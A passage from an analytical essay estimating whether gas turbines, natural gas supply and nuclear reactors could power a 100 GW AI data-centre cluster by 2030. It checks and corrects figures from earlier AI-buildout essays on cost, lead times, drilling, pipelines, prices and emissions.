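Far less capacity is in operation. At current shipment rates, the same shares imply that the two companies send about 7 GW of generating equipment a year to data centre customers worldwide, and the large turbines then need 18 months of site work. Probably several gigawatts are therefore already running on site. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, 2025), the early builders of on-site power included Elon Musk's xAI, at its Colossus site, and Meta, with its Orion project. They chose it mainly to avoid delays in connecting to the grid.

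### Does a plant take two years?

The two-year figure in Situational Awareness is a good estimate of construction time. GE Vernova's 18 months of site work after shipment, plus some preparation beforehand, comes to about two years.

Waiting for a turbine now takes longer than building the plant. According to Cavada, lead times were two years just after the pandemic and are now five years or more. A Siemens Energy turbine ordered today might arrive at the end of 2029 and be in service by the middle of 2031. GE Vernova says some customers' large turbines will ship in 2030 or 2031 and enter service in 2032 or 2033. A new combined-cycle plant therefore takes about four and a half to seven years from order to operation, so an ordinary customer who orders now will not have one running in 2030.

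Most of this queue formed after Aschenbrenner wrote. In January 2026, GE Vernova had sold its output only through 2028, according to Bloomberg's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). By October it was selling slots for 2032. A buyer who had ordered in mid-2024 would have had a much better chance of finishing by 2030.

Even then, an order for the whole cluster would have created a queue of its own. In mid-2025, GE Vernova had 55 GW under contract worldwide, and the cluster's 83 GW would have been about one and a half times that. Two years is a fair estimate for one plant when turbines are available, but not for a hundred at once.

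### Would the plants cost $100 billion?

Aschenbrenner's $100 billion leaves out the reserve, which raises the total to about $124 billion at his own price of $1,000 per kilowatt.

Prices have also risen. Strazik told investors in October that GE Vernova's 2026 orders would cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. That increase covers only the turbines, and a plant also needs boilers, a steam turbine, transformers, buildings and labour. Bigica describes a 66% rise in the cost of whole plants. A rise of that size would take $1,000 per kilowatt to about $1,660, or $206 billion for 124 GW.

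Dwarkesh Patel and Dean's figures imply a higher price still. They estimate that $2 trillion would buy about 66 GW of AI data centres in 2030, or about $30 billion per gigawatt, and that power generation makes up about 7% of the cost. Generation would therefore cost about $2.1 billion per gigawatt, or $2,100 per kilowatt, so a 124 GW fleet would cost about $260 billion.

The essay's $100 billion estimate is therefore too low by at least a factor of two, but this only slightly weakens its argument. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean estimate that a 100 GW cluster would cost about $3 trillion, three times Aschenbrenner's figure, so the power plants would still be less than a tenth of the total.

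### Could the buyer pay for faster expansion?

Dwarkesh Patel and Dean use this imbalance to argue that a turbine shortage need not last. Turbine makers hesitate to build factories because a factory takes decades to earn back its cost. They expanded in the early 2000s for a surge in electricity demand that never came, and the spare capacity nearly bankrupted some of them. AI companies could remove the risk by paying enough for turbines that a factory would earn back its cost in a few years.

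The figures support this argument. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean estimated in 2025 that the three big makers would earn about $100 billion from 100 GW of turbines over five years, while investing about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If buyers paid $200 billion instead, the extra $100 billion would cover twenty years of that investment. Doubling the cost of power would raise its share of a data centre's cost from about 7% to 14%.

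Delay is also expensive for a cluster's owner. Chips make up 60% to 70% of the cost of a data centre, and Dwarkesh Patel and Dean assume they lose their value in three years. At that rate, the chips in a $3 trillion cluster would lose more than $50 billion in value a month. An owner whose chips were waiting for electricity could pay an extra $210 billion for power and come out ahead if it arrived about four months sooner.

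Higher prices have already had some of the effect Dwarkesh Patel and Dean predict. GE Vernova is using customers' advance payments to secure parts for its expansion to 30 GW a year. Bloomberg reports that it has also talked frequently with the Trump administration about making more turbines. But Siemens Energy saw no reason in August to expand beyond its existing plans, despite strong orders and good margins. Its chief executive, Christian Bruch, said the company would "prioritize value over volume". A guarantee large enough to change that policy may be possible, but the current boom hasn't produced one.

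The harder limit is the time suppliers need to expand. The blades in the hottest part of an advanced turbine are often single crystals of a nickel alloy, because the boundaries between crystals in ordinary metal weaken at such temperatures. According to Penn State, few foundries can make these alloys, coatings and blades. Rotors need very large forgings, which also come from few suppliers. Experts at EPRI told POWER Magazine that many of these suppliers already serve several turbine makers, so a maker may gain little by signing up another. A new supplier of single-crystal blades also has to go through a complex qualification process before a maker can use its parts.

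This bottleneck shows signs of easing. Siemens Energy's sales staff, quoted by Instrumental, called large castings and forgings the tightest constraint. In August 2026, however, Bruch said the company had made substantial progress on them but would have "teething pains" for several more quarters. The castings and forgings that GE Vernova receives in 2027 will support its higher output in 2028. That lag suggests an order placed now would add little to production before 2028.

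New turbines also compete with old ones for parts. GE Vernova has 130 of its largest turbines in operation and another 195 under contract, all of which will need overhauls. Siemens Energy is expanding its casting operations in Florida but expects the vast majority of the castings to go to turbines already in service.

Skilled workers are another constraint. GE Vernova began hiring and training about a year before it raised output from 15 to 20 GW. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean estimate that building 100 GW would take 417,000 construction workers, based on the more than 5,000 people working on the 1.2 GW data centre in Abilene. That is about 5% of the 8 million US construction workers, but many of the jobs require workers in scarcer trades, such as electricians, of whom the country has 800,000. They think high pay could draw in enough people for the next few years. Their estimate assumes that all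 100 GW is under construction at once, and it may leave out many of the crews needed for a hundred power plants.

If money could overcome all this and all three makers reached their 2030 output two years early, they might ship about 20 GW more by the middle of 2029, which would raise the worldwide total from about 130 to 150 GW. A buyer who wanted more than a normal share would have to outbid other customers for their places in the queue.

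Bruch said that buyers who wanted turbines for other uses had postponed their decisions because so much capacity had gone to US data centres. An AI company could offer utilities far more for their slots than the turbines are worth to those utilities. But to get 83 GW, it would need more than half of the 150 GW, and many existing buyers are utilities and governments that need the plants to keep their grids reliable.

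## Is there enough natural gas to fuel it?

A 100 GW fleet of efficient gas plants would burn about 15 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day (Bcf/d), or 13% of US production. A fleet of simple turbines would burn about 23 Bcf/d, or 20%. American drillers could probably raise output by 15 Bcf/d in four years. Getting the gas to the plants, and keeping it flowing on the coldest days, would be harder.

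### From heat rate to gas demand

A plant's heat rate is the fuel energy it burns for each kilowatt-hour it produces. Americans measure it in British thermal units (Btu), each of which is enough heat to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. According to EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), a new combined-cycle plant burns 6,226 Btu per kilowatt-hour. A cubic foot of gas contains about 1,037 Btu, so the cluster's daily need is:

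100 million kW × 24 hours × 6,226 Btu ÷ 1,037 Btu per cubic foot = 14.4 billion cubic feet.

A heat rate of 6,226 Btu per kilowatt-hour means an efficiency of 55%, while turbine makers usually advertise about 60% for the same plant. The figures differ because EIA counts the heat that escapes with water vapour in the exhaust as part of the fuel's energy, and turbine makers don't.

The same sum for other plants gives these results, with shares based on the 113 Bcf/d that EIA expects the country to produce in 2026:

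| Plants | Heat rate (Btu/kWh) | Gas for 100 GW (Bcf/d) | Share of US production |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combined-cycle | 6,226 | 14.4 | 13% |
| Combined-cycle built 2010–2022, in actual use | 6,960 | 16.1 | 14% |
| All existing combined-cycle | 7,548 | 17.5 | 15% |
| Existing piston engines | 8,924 | 20.7 | 18% |
| New simple turbines | 9,142–9,447 | 21.2–21.9 | 19% |
| Existing simple turbines | 10,999 | 25.5 | 23% |

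EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source* gives the averages for existing plants, and its *Natural gas combined-cycle power plants increased utilization with improved technology* (2023) gives the figure for actual use. Plants on the grid burn more gas per unit of electricity than a new plant's rating, partly because they age and often run at part load. A cluster with a steady load would keep its plants closer to the rating, so 15 Bcf/d is a fair estimate for a combined-cycle fleet. For simple turbines, 23 Bcf/d falls between the figures for new and existing machines.

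Both estimates assume full power all year. If the cluster used 60% to 80% of its capacity on average, as large AI data centres do, a combined-cycle fleet would burn 9 to 12 Bcf/d. If the 100 GW covered only IT power, the fleet would burn 18 to 21 Bcf/d at full load. Pipelines have to be large enough for full load in either case.

The gas estimates in Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness are reasonably accurate. It estimates that Marcellus and Utica output of 36 billion cubic feet per day (Bcf/d) could fuel 150 GW of generators or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants. At those rates, 100 GW would require 24 Bcf/d with generators or 14.4 Bcf/d with combined-cycle plants. The lower figure almost exactly matches the one implied by EIA's heat rate. A footnote instead uses 0.13 kilowatt-hours per cubic foot, which implies 18.5 Bcf/d for 100 GW. Situational Awareness also says a 10 GW cluster would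 take "only a few percent" of US gas, but 1% to 2% would be enough.

### Wells and rigs

The well count has a larger error. Aschenbrenner assumes that each new well produces 0.01 Bcf/d, so his 1,200 wells would produce 12 Bcf/d, enough for 83 GW of combined-cycle plants or 50 GW of generators. Supplying 100 GW would take 1,440 wells with combined-cycle plants or 2,400 with generators. His 40 rigs, each drilling three wells a month, would need 12 to 20 months to drill them.

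His footnote on maintaining production is wrong by about a factor of ten. He assumes that each well yields 20 Bcf over its life and concludes that two new wells a month, which a single rig could drill, would replace the gas the cluster burns. Two wells would yield 40 Bcf, but the cluster would burn 365 Bcf a month at 12 Bcf/d, or 438 Bcf at 14.4 Bcf/d. Replacing that would take 18 to 22 new wells a month, or six or seven rigs. Two wells a month would be about right for a 10 GW cluster, so he may have misplaced a decimal point.

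Six or seven rigs would still be too few at first, because shale wells decline quickly. Gas barely moves through dense shale, so drillers crack the rock around a well by pumping in water and sand at high pressure. Gas next to the cracks rushes out in the first months. After that, the pressure is lower and the well depends on gas seeping from rock further away.

The essay's numbers imply a decline of this kind. A well that kept producing 0.01 Bcf/d would use up its 20 Bcf in five and a half years, yet shale wells can produce for decades. A simple curve that fits both numbers over a 30-year life is:

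output after *t* years = 0.01 Bcf/d ÷ (1 + 0.51*t*).

On this curve, a well loses a third of its output in the first year, half by the end of the second year and 84% by the tenth. Many real wells decline faster, losing half or more in their first year.

Decline affects the build-up too, because the first wells are already fading while rigs drill the last ones. With 40 rigs working throughout, the curve gives these results:

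| | Aschenbrenner | Combined-cycle, 14.4 Bcf/d | Generators, 24 Bcf/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells needed, ignoring decline | 1,200 | 1,440 | 2,400 |
| Wells needed, with decline | – | 1,900 | 3,800 |
| Time for 40 rigs, with decline | less than a year (ignoring decline) | 16 months | 32 months |
| Rigs to hold output steady at first | – | 16 | 23 |
| Rigs to hold output steady in the long run | 1 | 7 | 12 |

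The region's recent record suggests similar numbers. Aschenbrenner puts the Marcellus rig count at 40 in 2024, when Appalachian output was roughly level at 36 Bcf/d. At that ratio, it would take 16 rigs to hold output steady at 14.4 Bcf/d and 27 to hold it at 24 Bcf/d. The true need may be somewhat higher, since producers can also maintain output by finishing wells they drilled earlier. They have been doing so in 2026, and Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (2026) reports that Appalachia's stock of unfinished wells has fallen below 500 for the first time since 2022.

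His conclusion about drilling still holds after these corrections. The Marcellus had about 80 rigs in 2019, so adding 40 would return it to a level it has already sustained. If the rigs started in 2027, even 32 months of drilling would finish before the end of 2030, and the power plants would take longer to be ready than the drilling.

### Who else wants the gas

National gas output is growing quickly. In September, EIA forecast that marketed production would rise by 4.5 Bcf/d in 2026 and 4.6 Bcf/d in 2027. In November, it forecast that production of dry gas, which is gas with the heavier liquids removed, would rise from 107.6 Bcf/d in 2025 to 113.0 in 2026 and 117.6 in 2027. At that pace, the cluster's 15 Bcf/d equals about three years of growth, and 23 Bcf/d equals nearly five.

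Much of the new gas already has buyers. Producers add 10 Bcf/d between 2025 and 2027. Exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled to a liquid for shipping, take 3.9 Bcf/d of that, and US consumption takes another 2.5 Bcf/d. That leaves about 3.5 Bcf/d, mainly for pipeline exports and storage.

The cluster would compete for gas mainly with LNG exporters. EIA expects US LNG exports to rise from 15.1 Bcf/d in 2025 to 17.6 in 2026 and 19.0 in 2027 as new terminals start up. The cluster would burn about as much gas as the US exported as LNG in 2025, a volume the industry took nearly ten years to reach.

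The war between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has made US LNG exports much more profitable. Tanker strikes and other disruption have kept LNG shipments through the Strait of Hormuz well below pre-war levels. According to EIA, benchmark prices rose between February and October from $11.27 to $28.51 per million Btu in Europe and from $10.82 to $28.59 in East Asia. EIA forecasts that the US benchmark, the price at the Henry Hub pipeline junction in Louisiana, will average only $3.37 in 2026.

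A gap this large can persist because exporters cannot ship more gas than their terminals can liquefy. The war has therefore had less effect on the volume of US exports than on the incentive to expand them. On 1 December the US government authorised a 15.45% increase in exports from Cheniere Energy's Corpus Christi terminal in Texas, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Approves Additional LNG Exports from Corpus Christi LNG* (2026). If prices abroad stay high, terminals that companies commit to now could compete with the cluster for gas around 2030.

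If production would otherwise keep growing by 4.6 Bcf/d a year, and other buyers took all of that growth, supplying a combined-cycle fleet with another 15 Bcf/d within four years would require total growth of 8.4 Bcf/d a year. A fleet of simple turbines would need 23 Bcf/d, which would require growth of more than 10 Bcf/d a year. US output grew by roughly 9 Bcf/d in both 2018 and 2019, at Henry Hub prices of about $3 or less. That is fast enough for the combined-cycle fleet, though it lasted two years rather than four, and too slow for the simple turbines.

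Aschenbrenner relies on a longer trend, writing that US gas production has more than doubled in a decade and that another doubling could power several such clusters. His footnote shows that he means shale gas, which grew partly by replacing gas from older kinds of wells. In EIA's figures, total dry gas output grows about 4.5% a year between 2024 and 2027, and at that rate it would take almost 16 years to double. But the cluster doesn't need output to double, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the trend continuing.

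*The Rise of AI*, a study from the National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), a think tank critical of policies that favour renewables, reaches a similar estimate for the whole AI industry. It estimates that the industry will need 75 to 100 GW of new generation by 2030, most of it gas-fired, and that the extra gas will equal 10% to 20% of US production. The study describes this as technically possible alongside similar growth in LNG exports, with institutions and regulation as the main obstacles. Its figures are consistent with EIA's heat rates. But if one cluster used 100 GW, all the other AI data centres would need gas on top of that.

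EIA's long-range projections are much more conservative. Power plants burned 35.2 Bcf/d of gas in 2025, and EIA's *Domestic and international demand drive natural gas production growth* (2026) projects that this will rise by 2.9 to 15.2 Bcf/d by 2050 in most scenarios. The cluster alone would add as much as the top of that range, but twenty years earlier. However, the projections reflect how much gas EIA expects customers to want, so they are weak evidence of how much drillers could produce for a new customer willing to pay.

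### Getting gas out of Appalachia

Gas output is hardly growing in Appalachia, the region Aschenbrenner chose. EIA expects it to rise by 0.6 Bcf/d in 2026 and 0.3 Bcf/d in 2027. When US production set a record in July 2026, the increase came from Texas and New Mexico while Appalachian output fell, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *US Gas Production Hits Record in July* (2026).

RBN Energy's *Don't Stop Believin'* describes Appalachia's gas reserves as massive and attributes the plateau in production, between 34 and 36 Bcf/d, to local demand, pipeline capacity and prices rather than geology. These three are connected because once the pipelines out of the region are full, any extra gas has to be sold locally, which lowers the local price, and producers stop drilling. Boyd (2025), in *Regional, National Indicators Suggest Greater Demand Call For Appalachian Natural Gas*, reports that full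 pipelines and very low prices held production growth below 1 Bcf/d for 2023 and 2024 combined.

New pipelines can open years later than planned. The developers of the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which runs from West Virginia to southern Virginia, planned to open it in 2018, but lawsuits and permit disputes delayed it until 2024. It carries up to 2 Bcf/d, enough for about 13 GW of combined-cycle plants, so carrying the cluster's gas out of Appalachia would take seven or eight more pipelines of that size.

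The builder could avoid most of this by putting the power plants at the gas field. The gas would travel through short local lines, and the cluster would provide the missing local demand. RBN Energy (2025) reports that EQT, one of the region's largest producers, already expects output to grow mainly because of new power plants within the region. EQT expects demand for Appalachian gas to rise by 6 to 7 Bcf/d over six years. EQT benefits from optimistic forecasts, but even this increase, which covers all customers, is less than half of what the cluster would burn.

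S&P Global's analysts expected north-eastern output to stay level through 2027 and then grow significantly, helped by higher prices, demand from power plants and new pipelines. A commitment to buy 15 Bcf/d would raise prices and demand immediately. The slow growth of recent years is therefore a poor guide to how much gas Appalachian drillers could supply to a nearby cluster, although it does indicate how little they could send elsewhere.

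Texas and Louisiana are the obvious alternatives. EIA forecasts that gas production will grow by 1.7 Bcf/d in 2026 and 2.2 Bcf/d in 2027 in the Permian basin of Texas and New Mexico, and by 1.4 and 1.3 Bcf/d in the Haynesville shale of Louisiana and Texas. All of that growth together would meet less than half of the cluster's needs. Most Permian gas is a by-product of oil, so producers there base their drilling mainly on the oil price, and a gas buyer has less influence over them. Haynesville drilling responds more directly to gas prices, but the shale is close to the Gulf Coast's LNG terminals, where exporters compete for the same gas.

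### Cold days and firm contracts

A cluster that runs all year would compete with heating for gas in winter. EIA expects homes and commercial buildings to use an average of 36.4 Bcf/d between November 2026 and March 2027. The cluster would add 15 Bcf/d to that, or about 2,300 Bcf over the five months. That is more than half of the 3,969 Bcf EIA expected the country to have in storage at the start of the season.

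Severe cold reduces gas supply just as heating demand peaks, because water in wells and surface equipment freezes and blocks the flow. The cluster might then need stored gas that others also rely on. Freezing sharply cut Appalachian output during a winter storm in December 2022. The eastern United States had another cold winter in early 2026, after which its gas storage was 11% below the five-year average. EIA names a storm from that winter, Fern, as one reason average wholesale electricity prices rose in 2026.

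Gas customers can reserve pipeline space with a firm transport contract, which they pay for whether or not any gas flows. Interruptible service is cheaper, but the pipeline operator can cut it off when firm customers need the space. Gas utilities hold much of the firm capacity on pipelines in the Northeast because they have to heat homes on the coldest day of the year. A new customer therefore has to pay for new capacity, buy someone else's rights or accept interruptions.

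The gas itself needs a separate supply contract. According to RBN Energy, EQT has signed ten-year deals to supply two utilities, Duke Energy and Southern Company, with a total of 1.2 Bcf/d through the Mountain Valley Pipeline from 2027. That much gas would run about 8 GW of combined-cycle plants, and the cluster would need twelve or thirteen times as much. Even with a firm contract, supply can fall short when wells freeze.

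Many gas plants keep diesel on site for such emergencies. A 100 GW combined-cycle fleet would burn about 2.7 million barrels of diesel a day, so a ten-day reserve would be about 27 million barrels. EIA expected US stocks of diesel and similar fuels to fall below 100 million barrels in September 2026, partly because of the war. The builder could fill its tanks over several years, but refilling them in the middle of a cold winter would be difficult.

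Pausing the cluster for a few days would be simpler. Four days a year is only 1% of its running time, and a pause would free 15 Bcf/d, about 40% of what homes and commercial buildings use on an average winter day. But it would be expensive, because the chips lose more than $1.6 billion in value each day at the depreciation rate Dwarkesh Patel and Dean assume. An owner would pay a great deal for firm supply to avoid a pause, but officials facing a heating shortage might order one anyway.

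### What would happen to gas prices?

EIA's recent forecasts give a rough idea of how sensitive prices are, although they involve much smaller changes in demand. In January 2026 the agency expected demand growth to exceed supply growth by 1.6 Bcf/d in 2027, a gap equal to about 1.5% of US production. According to Energy Now's *US EIA Projects Henry Hub Natural Gas Spot Prices to Fall Slightly*, it forecast that this would raise the Henry Hub price by almost a third, from just under $3.50 per million Btu to nearly $4.60.

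Weather alone can move gas prices substantially. In November, EIA cut its winter price forecast by 16% from October's, after a warm start to the month led it to expect an extra 67 Bcf in storage. The cluster would burn that much in four and a half days. If the cluster switched on all at once, without new wells to supply it, prices would rise far above any of these forecasts.

Gas producers raise output when they have a few years' warning. EIA reports that the Henry Hub price rose by 60% in 2025 and that every producing region increased its output. Production kept growing in 2026 even though the price slipped. EIA's January forecast was based on an expected shortage, but by November the agency expected production to outpace demand in 2027 and the price to average $2.88.

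Power companies would also burn less gas if it became expensive. In 2012 and 2015, when gas was cheap, combined-cycle plants raised their average output by more than seven percentage points of capacity, according to the EIA. Higher prices would shift some of that generation back to coal and free gas for the cluster, but coal plants are closing, so they could replace less gas than a decade ago.

A gas price of $4 to $6 seems a reasonable guess if the builder announces the cluster several years ahead and supplies it mostly from new wells. The price could be much higher if pipelines are late or LNG exports grow faster than expected. Other US consumers would pay most of the extra cost. They use about 92 Bcf/d, so each $1 increase in the price would eventually cost them around $35 billion a year, nearly twice the cluster's own fuel bill at 2026 prices.

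### Fuel cost and emissions

The cluster's annual fuel bill would be small beside the price of its chips:

| Henry Hub price per million Btu | Combined-cycle, 15 Bcf/d | Simple turbines, 23 Bcf/d |
|---|---|---|
| $2.88 (EIA's November forecast for 2027) | $16 billion | $25 billion |
| $3.37 (EIA's November forecast for 2026) | $19 billion | $29 billion |
| $4.60 (EIA's January forecast for 2027) | $26 billion | $40 billion |
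| $10 | $57 billion | $87 billion |

Pipeline charges would add to these figures, although the gas itself might cost less than the Henry Hub price if the cluster were in Appalachia. At $3.37, a year of fuel for combined-cycle plants would cost less than the chips in a $3 trillion cluster lose in value in two weeks. Even at $10, it would cost little more than they lose in a month. The owner could therefore outbid nearly every other American buyer of gas, so the effect on everyone else's bills is a more likely obstacle than the cluster's own fuel costs.

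Burning gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu. A combined-cycle fleet would emit about 300 million tonnes a year, or 6% of the 4.8 billion tonnes that EIA expects from all US energy use in 2026. Simple turbines would emit about 460 million tonnes, or nearly 10%. EIA expects US emissions to fall by 1.7% in 2026. The combined-cycle fleet would cancel out more than three years of reductions at that rate.

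Leaks would add to the warming, because natural gas is mostly methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide. Each 1% of the gas that leaked between the well and the plant would have the same warming effect over a century as emitting about 30 million more tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If higher gas prices led other power companies to burn more coal, that would add further emissions.

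Carbon capture could remove most of the carbon dioxide from the plants' exhaust. But under EIA's April assumptions, a combined-cycle plant that captures 95% of its emissions costs more than two and a half times as much to build as an ordinary one and burns about 16% more fuel. With capture, the cluster would need almost 17 Bcf/d of gas and storage for about 320 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, several times what all the world's capture projects handle today.

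## Could nuclear reactors supply it?

Reactors could not supply the cluster by 2030. A constant 100 GW would take about 99 large reactors, more than the United States operates today. The next large ones are unlikely to run before the mid-2030s. Restarting and upgrading old reactors, and perhaps building a few small ones, could add 3 to 8 GW by around 2030.

### A second American fleet

The newest American reactors are AP1000s, a design by Westinghouse. EIA's *How many nuclear power plants are in the United States* lists the latest at 1,114 MW, or about 1.1 GW. A reactor stops for several weeks every year and a half or two for refuelling, and a well-run one averages about 92% of its capacity:

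100 GW ÷ (1.1 GW × 0.92) = 99 reactors.

In March 2026 the United States had 94 operating reactors with a capacity of 98.4 GW, according to EIA's *Nuclear explained*. Their capacity factor in 2025 was 91%, so they generate about 90 GW on average, which is less than the cluster would use.

Ninety-nine reactors would supply enough electricity over a year, but 91 of them have to be running at any moment. If operators spread refuelling evenly, about eight are off at a time, which leaves none spare for a breakdown. The cluster would need a grid connection or up to nine more reactors to cover such gaps.

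### What happened at Vogtle

Georgia Power and its partners built the only two AP1000s in the United States, units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. *US Continues To Operate Largest Fleet Of Commercial Nuclear Plants In World* (Dalton, 2025) gives the dates when they began commercial operation.

| Step | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application | March 2008 | March 2008 |
| Licence to build and operate | February 2012 | February 2012 |
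| First concrete for the reactor building | March 2013 | November 2013 |
| Planned start of operation | 2016 | 2017 |
| Commercial operation | July 2023 | April 2024 |

Each unit took more than ten years from first concrete to operation, and 15 or 16 from the licence application. The partners expected to pay about $14 billion for the pair and ended up paying about $35 billion, including financing.

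Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design when work began, so crews sometimes built from drawings that later changed. A factory in Louisiana delivered prefabricated sections late and with defects. Losses on Vogtle and a similar project in South Carolina pushed Westinghouse into bankruptcy in 2017, and Georgia Power's parent company had to take over management of Vogtle. Crews later redid much of the electrical work on unit 3, and the pandemic kept many workers away.

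Energy Secretary Chris Wright blames bad planning, supply chain problems and the pandemic, and expects the next AP1000s to do much better (McDermott and Daly, 2026, *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*). His optimism is partly reasonable because the design is now complete and Chinese builders, who needed about nine years for their first AP1000s, plan to finish later ones in five or six. But the Vogtle workforce has moved on to other jobs, and a rush to build 99 reactors would strain the same kinds of suppliers that failed the first time.

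### What 99 reactors would cost

At Vogtle's price of $17.5 billion per reactor, 99 reactors would cost $1.7 trillion. The lower prices in this table are assumptions about repeat builds:

| Assumption | Per kilowatt | Per reactor | 99 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle's price | $15,700 | $17.5 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| About a third below Vogtle | $10,000 | $11 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Ten reactors for $80 billion | $7,300 | $8 billion | $790 billion |
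| A long and successful series | $5,000 | $5.5 billion | $540 billion |

The third row uses the federal government's partnership with Westinghouse's owners to build at least $80 billion worth of reactors. The partnership doesn't specify the number of reactors, so ten is a guess based on the government's other plans.

Repeating a reactor design has had mixed results elsewhere. Unit 4 at Vogtle cost perhaps 20% to 30% less than unit 3, and South Korea's costs fell as its builders repeated their designs. France standardised its reactors more than almost any other country, yet its costs per kilowatt rose over the programme.

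Even in the cheapest row, the reactors would cost at least twice the $206 billion to $260 billion that a gas fleet would. An owner spending about $3 trillion on the cluster could perhaps afford the middle rows, especially as reactors run for 60 years or more. The wait would be harder to accept, because chips lose most of their value in about three years and reactors for a 2030 cluster would have had to be ordered by about 2020.

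### How fast countries have built reactors

Ninety-nine reactors have a nameplate capacity of 109 GW. Finishing them in the four years from 2027 to 2030 would mean completing 27 GW a year. No country has come close, as these approximate figures show:

| Programme | Average added per year | Best year | Construction time per reactor | Years to build 109 GW at the average rate | At the best year's rate |
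|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1971–1990 | 4.6 GW | 10 GW | 5–6 years at first, later 10 or more | 24 | 11 |
| France, 1981–1990 | 4.2 GW | 7 GW | 5–7 years | 26 | 16 |
| China, 2015–2024 | 3.5 GW | 8 GW | 5–7 years | 31 | 14 |

China's average is about to rise. The country had 57 reactors with 55.3 GW of capacity in 2024, according to EIA's *The United States operates the world's largest nuclear power plant fleet*, and its government has approved about ten more in most years since 2022. Completions could therefore reach 10 GW a year around 2030, which would match the best American year.

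The table understates what a determined country could do, because France had only about 54 million people in 1980. Scaled up to the present US population, France's average pace would be about 26 GW a year, almost exactly what the cluster needs. But France already had an active nuclear industry, and it still took six years from committing to its programme in 1974 to connecting the first of the new reactors in 1980. If the United States made a similar commitment in 2027 and did just as well, it would finish its first reactors around 2033 and the 99th around 2037.

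### Restarts

Three closed reactors are being restored to service. In Michigan, Holtec International is reviving the 805 MW Palisades plant, which shut in 2022. Wright expected it to run again before the end of 2026, according to *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year* (Combs, 2026). Loading the fuel took from August to November, partly because one fuel assembly tilted over and engineers had to build a machine to retrieve it. By 30 November the reactor was fuelled and closed but still cold, according to *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (World Nuclear News, 2026). Holtec still has to test the safety systems, heat the reactor, start the chain reaction and connect the generator, so a start in early 2027 seems at least as likely as one in December.

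Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, plans to restart the 835 MW Crane plant in Pennsylvania in 2027, and Microsoft has agreed to buy its output. Crane is the former Three Mile Island unit 1, next to the reactor that partly melted down in 1979. Constellation says the work is ahead of schedule. *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found no significant environmental impact. In September, Constellation was still waiting for an exemption and three licence amendments.

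The third is Duane Arnold in Iowa, with 615 MW. Its owner, NextEra Energy, has a 25-year contract with Google and a federal loan of up to $1.9 billion, and aims to restart the reactor in early 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026).

The three restarts would together add 2.3 GW. Few other closed reactors can be restarted, because owners have already started dismantling most of them. Connecting a restarted plant to the grid can also be difficult. For Crane, Constellation arranged to transfer 760 MW of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). If the Philadelphia plant closes, the grid will gain much less than Crane's 835 MW.

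### Upgrades of running reactors

Operators can get more electricity from a working reactor by measuring its heat output more precisely, using more highly enriched fuel, or fitting larger pumps, turbines and generators. In autumn 2026 Constellation signed 20-year contracts with Google and Amazon to support such upgrades. The Google deal is for 890 MW, and the Amazon deal, at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, is for 190 MW (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*).

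Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* puts the Google deal at $4.3 billion, or about $4,800 per kilowatt. That is less than a third of Vogtle's price per kilowatt. The federal government has also conditionally offered to lend Constellation $5 billion to raise the output of 15 reactors in three states, according to Canary Media's *The DOE announces $5B loan to Constellation for nuclear uprates*, although the loan may cover some of the same work as the Google deal.

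A presidential order of May 2025 sets a goal of 5 GW of upgrades by 2030. Operators need the NRC's approval for each one and do much of the work while a reactor is down for refuelling, so a large upgrade can take several years. Some of the capacity now under contract will probably come online after 2030.

### The first small reactors

Small modular reactors produce up to about 300 MW each, and their developers hope to make most of the parts in factories. EIA says the designs are meant to reduce capital costs and allow more choice of site. If each reactor had a capacity of 300 MW and the same capacity factor, the cluster would need about 360 of them.

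Only a few new reactors could be running by the end of 2030. Kairos Power plans a 50 MW reactor in Tennessee for 2030, with Google as the customer. TerraPower is building a 345 MW reactor in Wyoming and has aimed for 2030 or 2031. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, hopes to start a 300 MW reactor in the early 2030s. The first units of a new design usually run late, so half a gigawatt by the end of 2030 would be a good result.

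TerraPower's reactor also needs fuel enriched to almost 20%, compared with less than 5% in ordinary reactors. Russia was for years the only commercial supplier of that fuel, and US production is still very small.

### Why redirected output adds no electricity

Technology companies have also bought the output of reactors that were already running. Amazon has a contract for up to 1.9 GW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, beside the campus that Aschenbrenner mentions. Meta has contracts for 1.1 GW from a plant in Illinois and about 2.1 GW from two in Ohio. These deals cover about 5 GW, more than all three restarts combined.

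Deals to buy power from existing reactors create very little new supply, because a reactor with a 91% capacity factor has almost no unused output. If a data centre takes a gigawatt that used to go to homes and factories, another plant, usually gas-fired, has to replace it. If the cluster took the output of all 94 American reactors, it would get 90 GW, and everyone else would lose about a sixth of their electricity. The country would then have to build nearly as many gas plants as if the cluster had used gas from the start.

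The deals do help the data centre, which gets a large and steady supply without waiting for a new plant. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using some existing nuclear capacity in this way in the near term. It notes that nuclear plants have wide buffers of land where a data centre could stand. It also reports the legal objection to Amazon's original arrangement, that connecting directly to the plant would raise costs for other customers in the area.

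A contract does preserve supply if the reactor would otherwise have closed. Meta's deal with a nuclear plant in Illinois takes effect in 2027, when the plant's state subsidy ends. Without a buyer, the owner might have shut it down.

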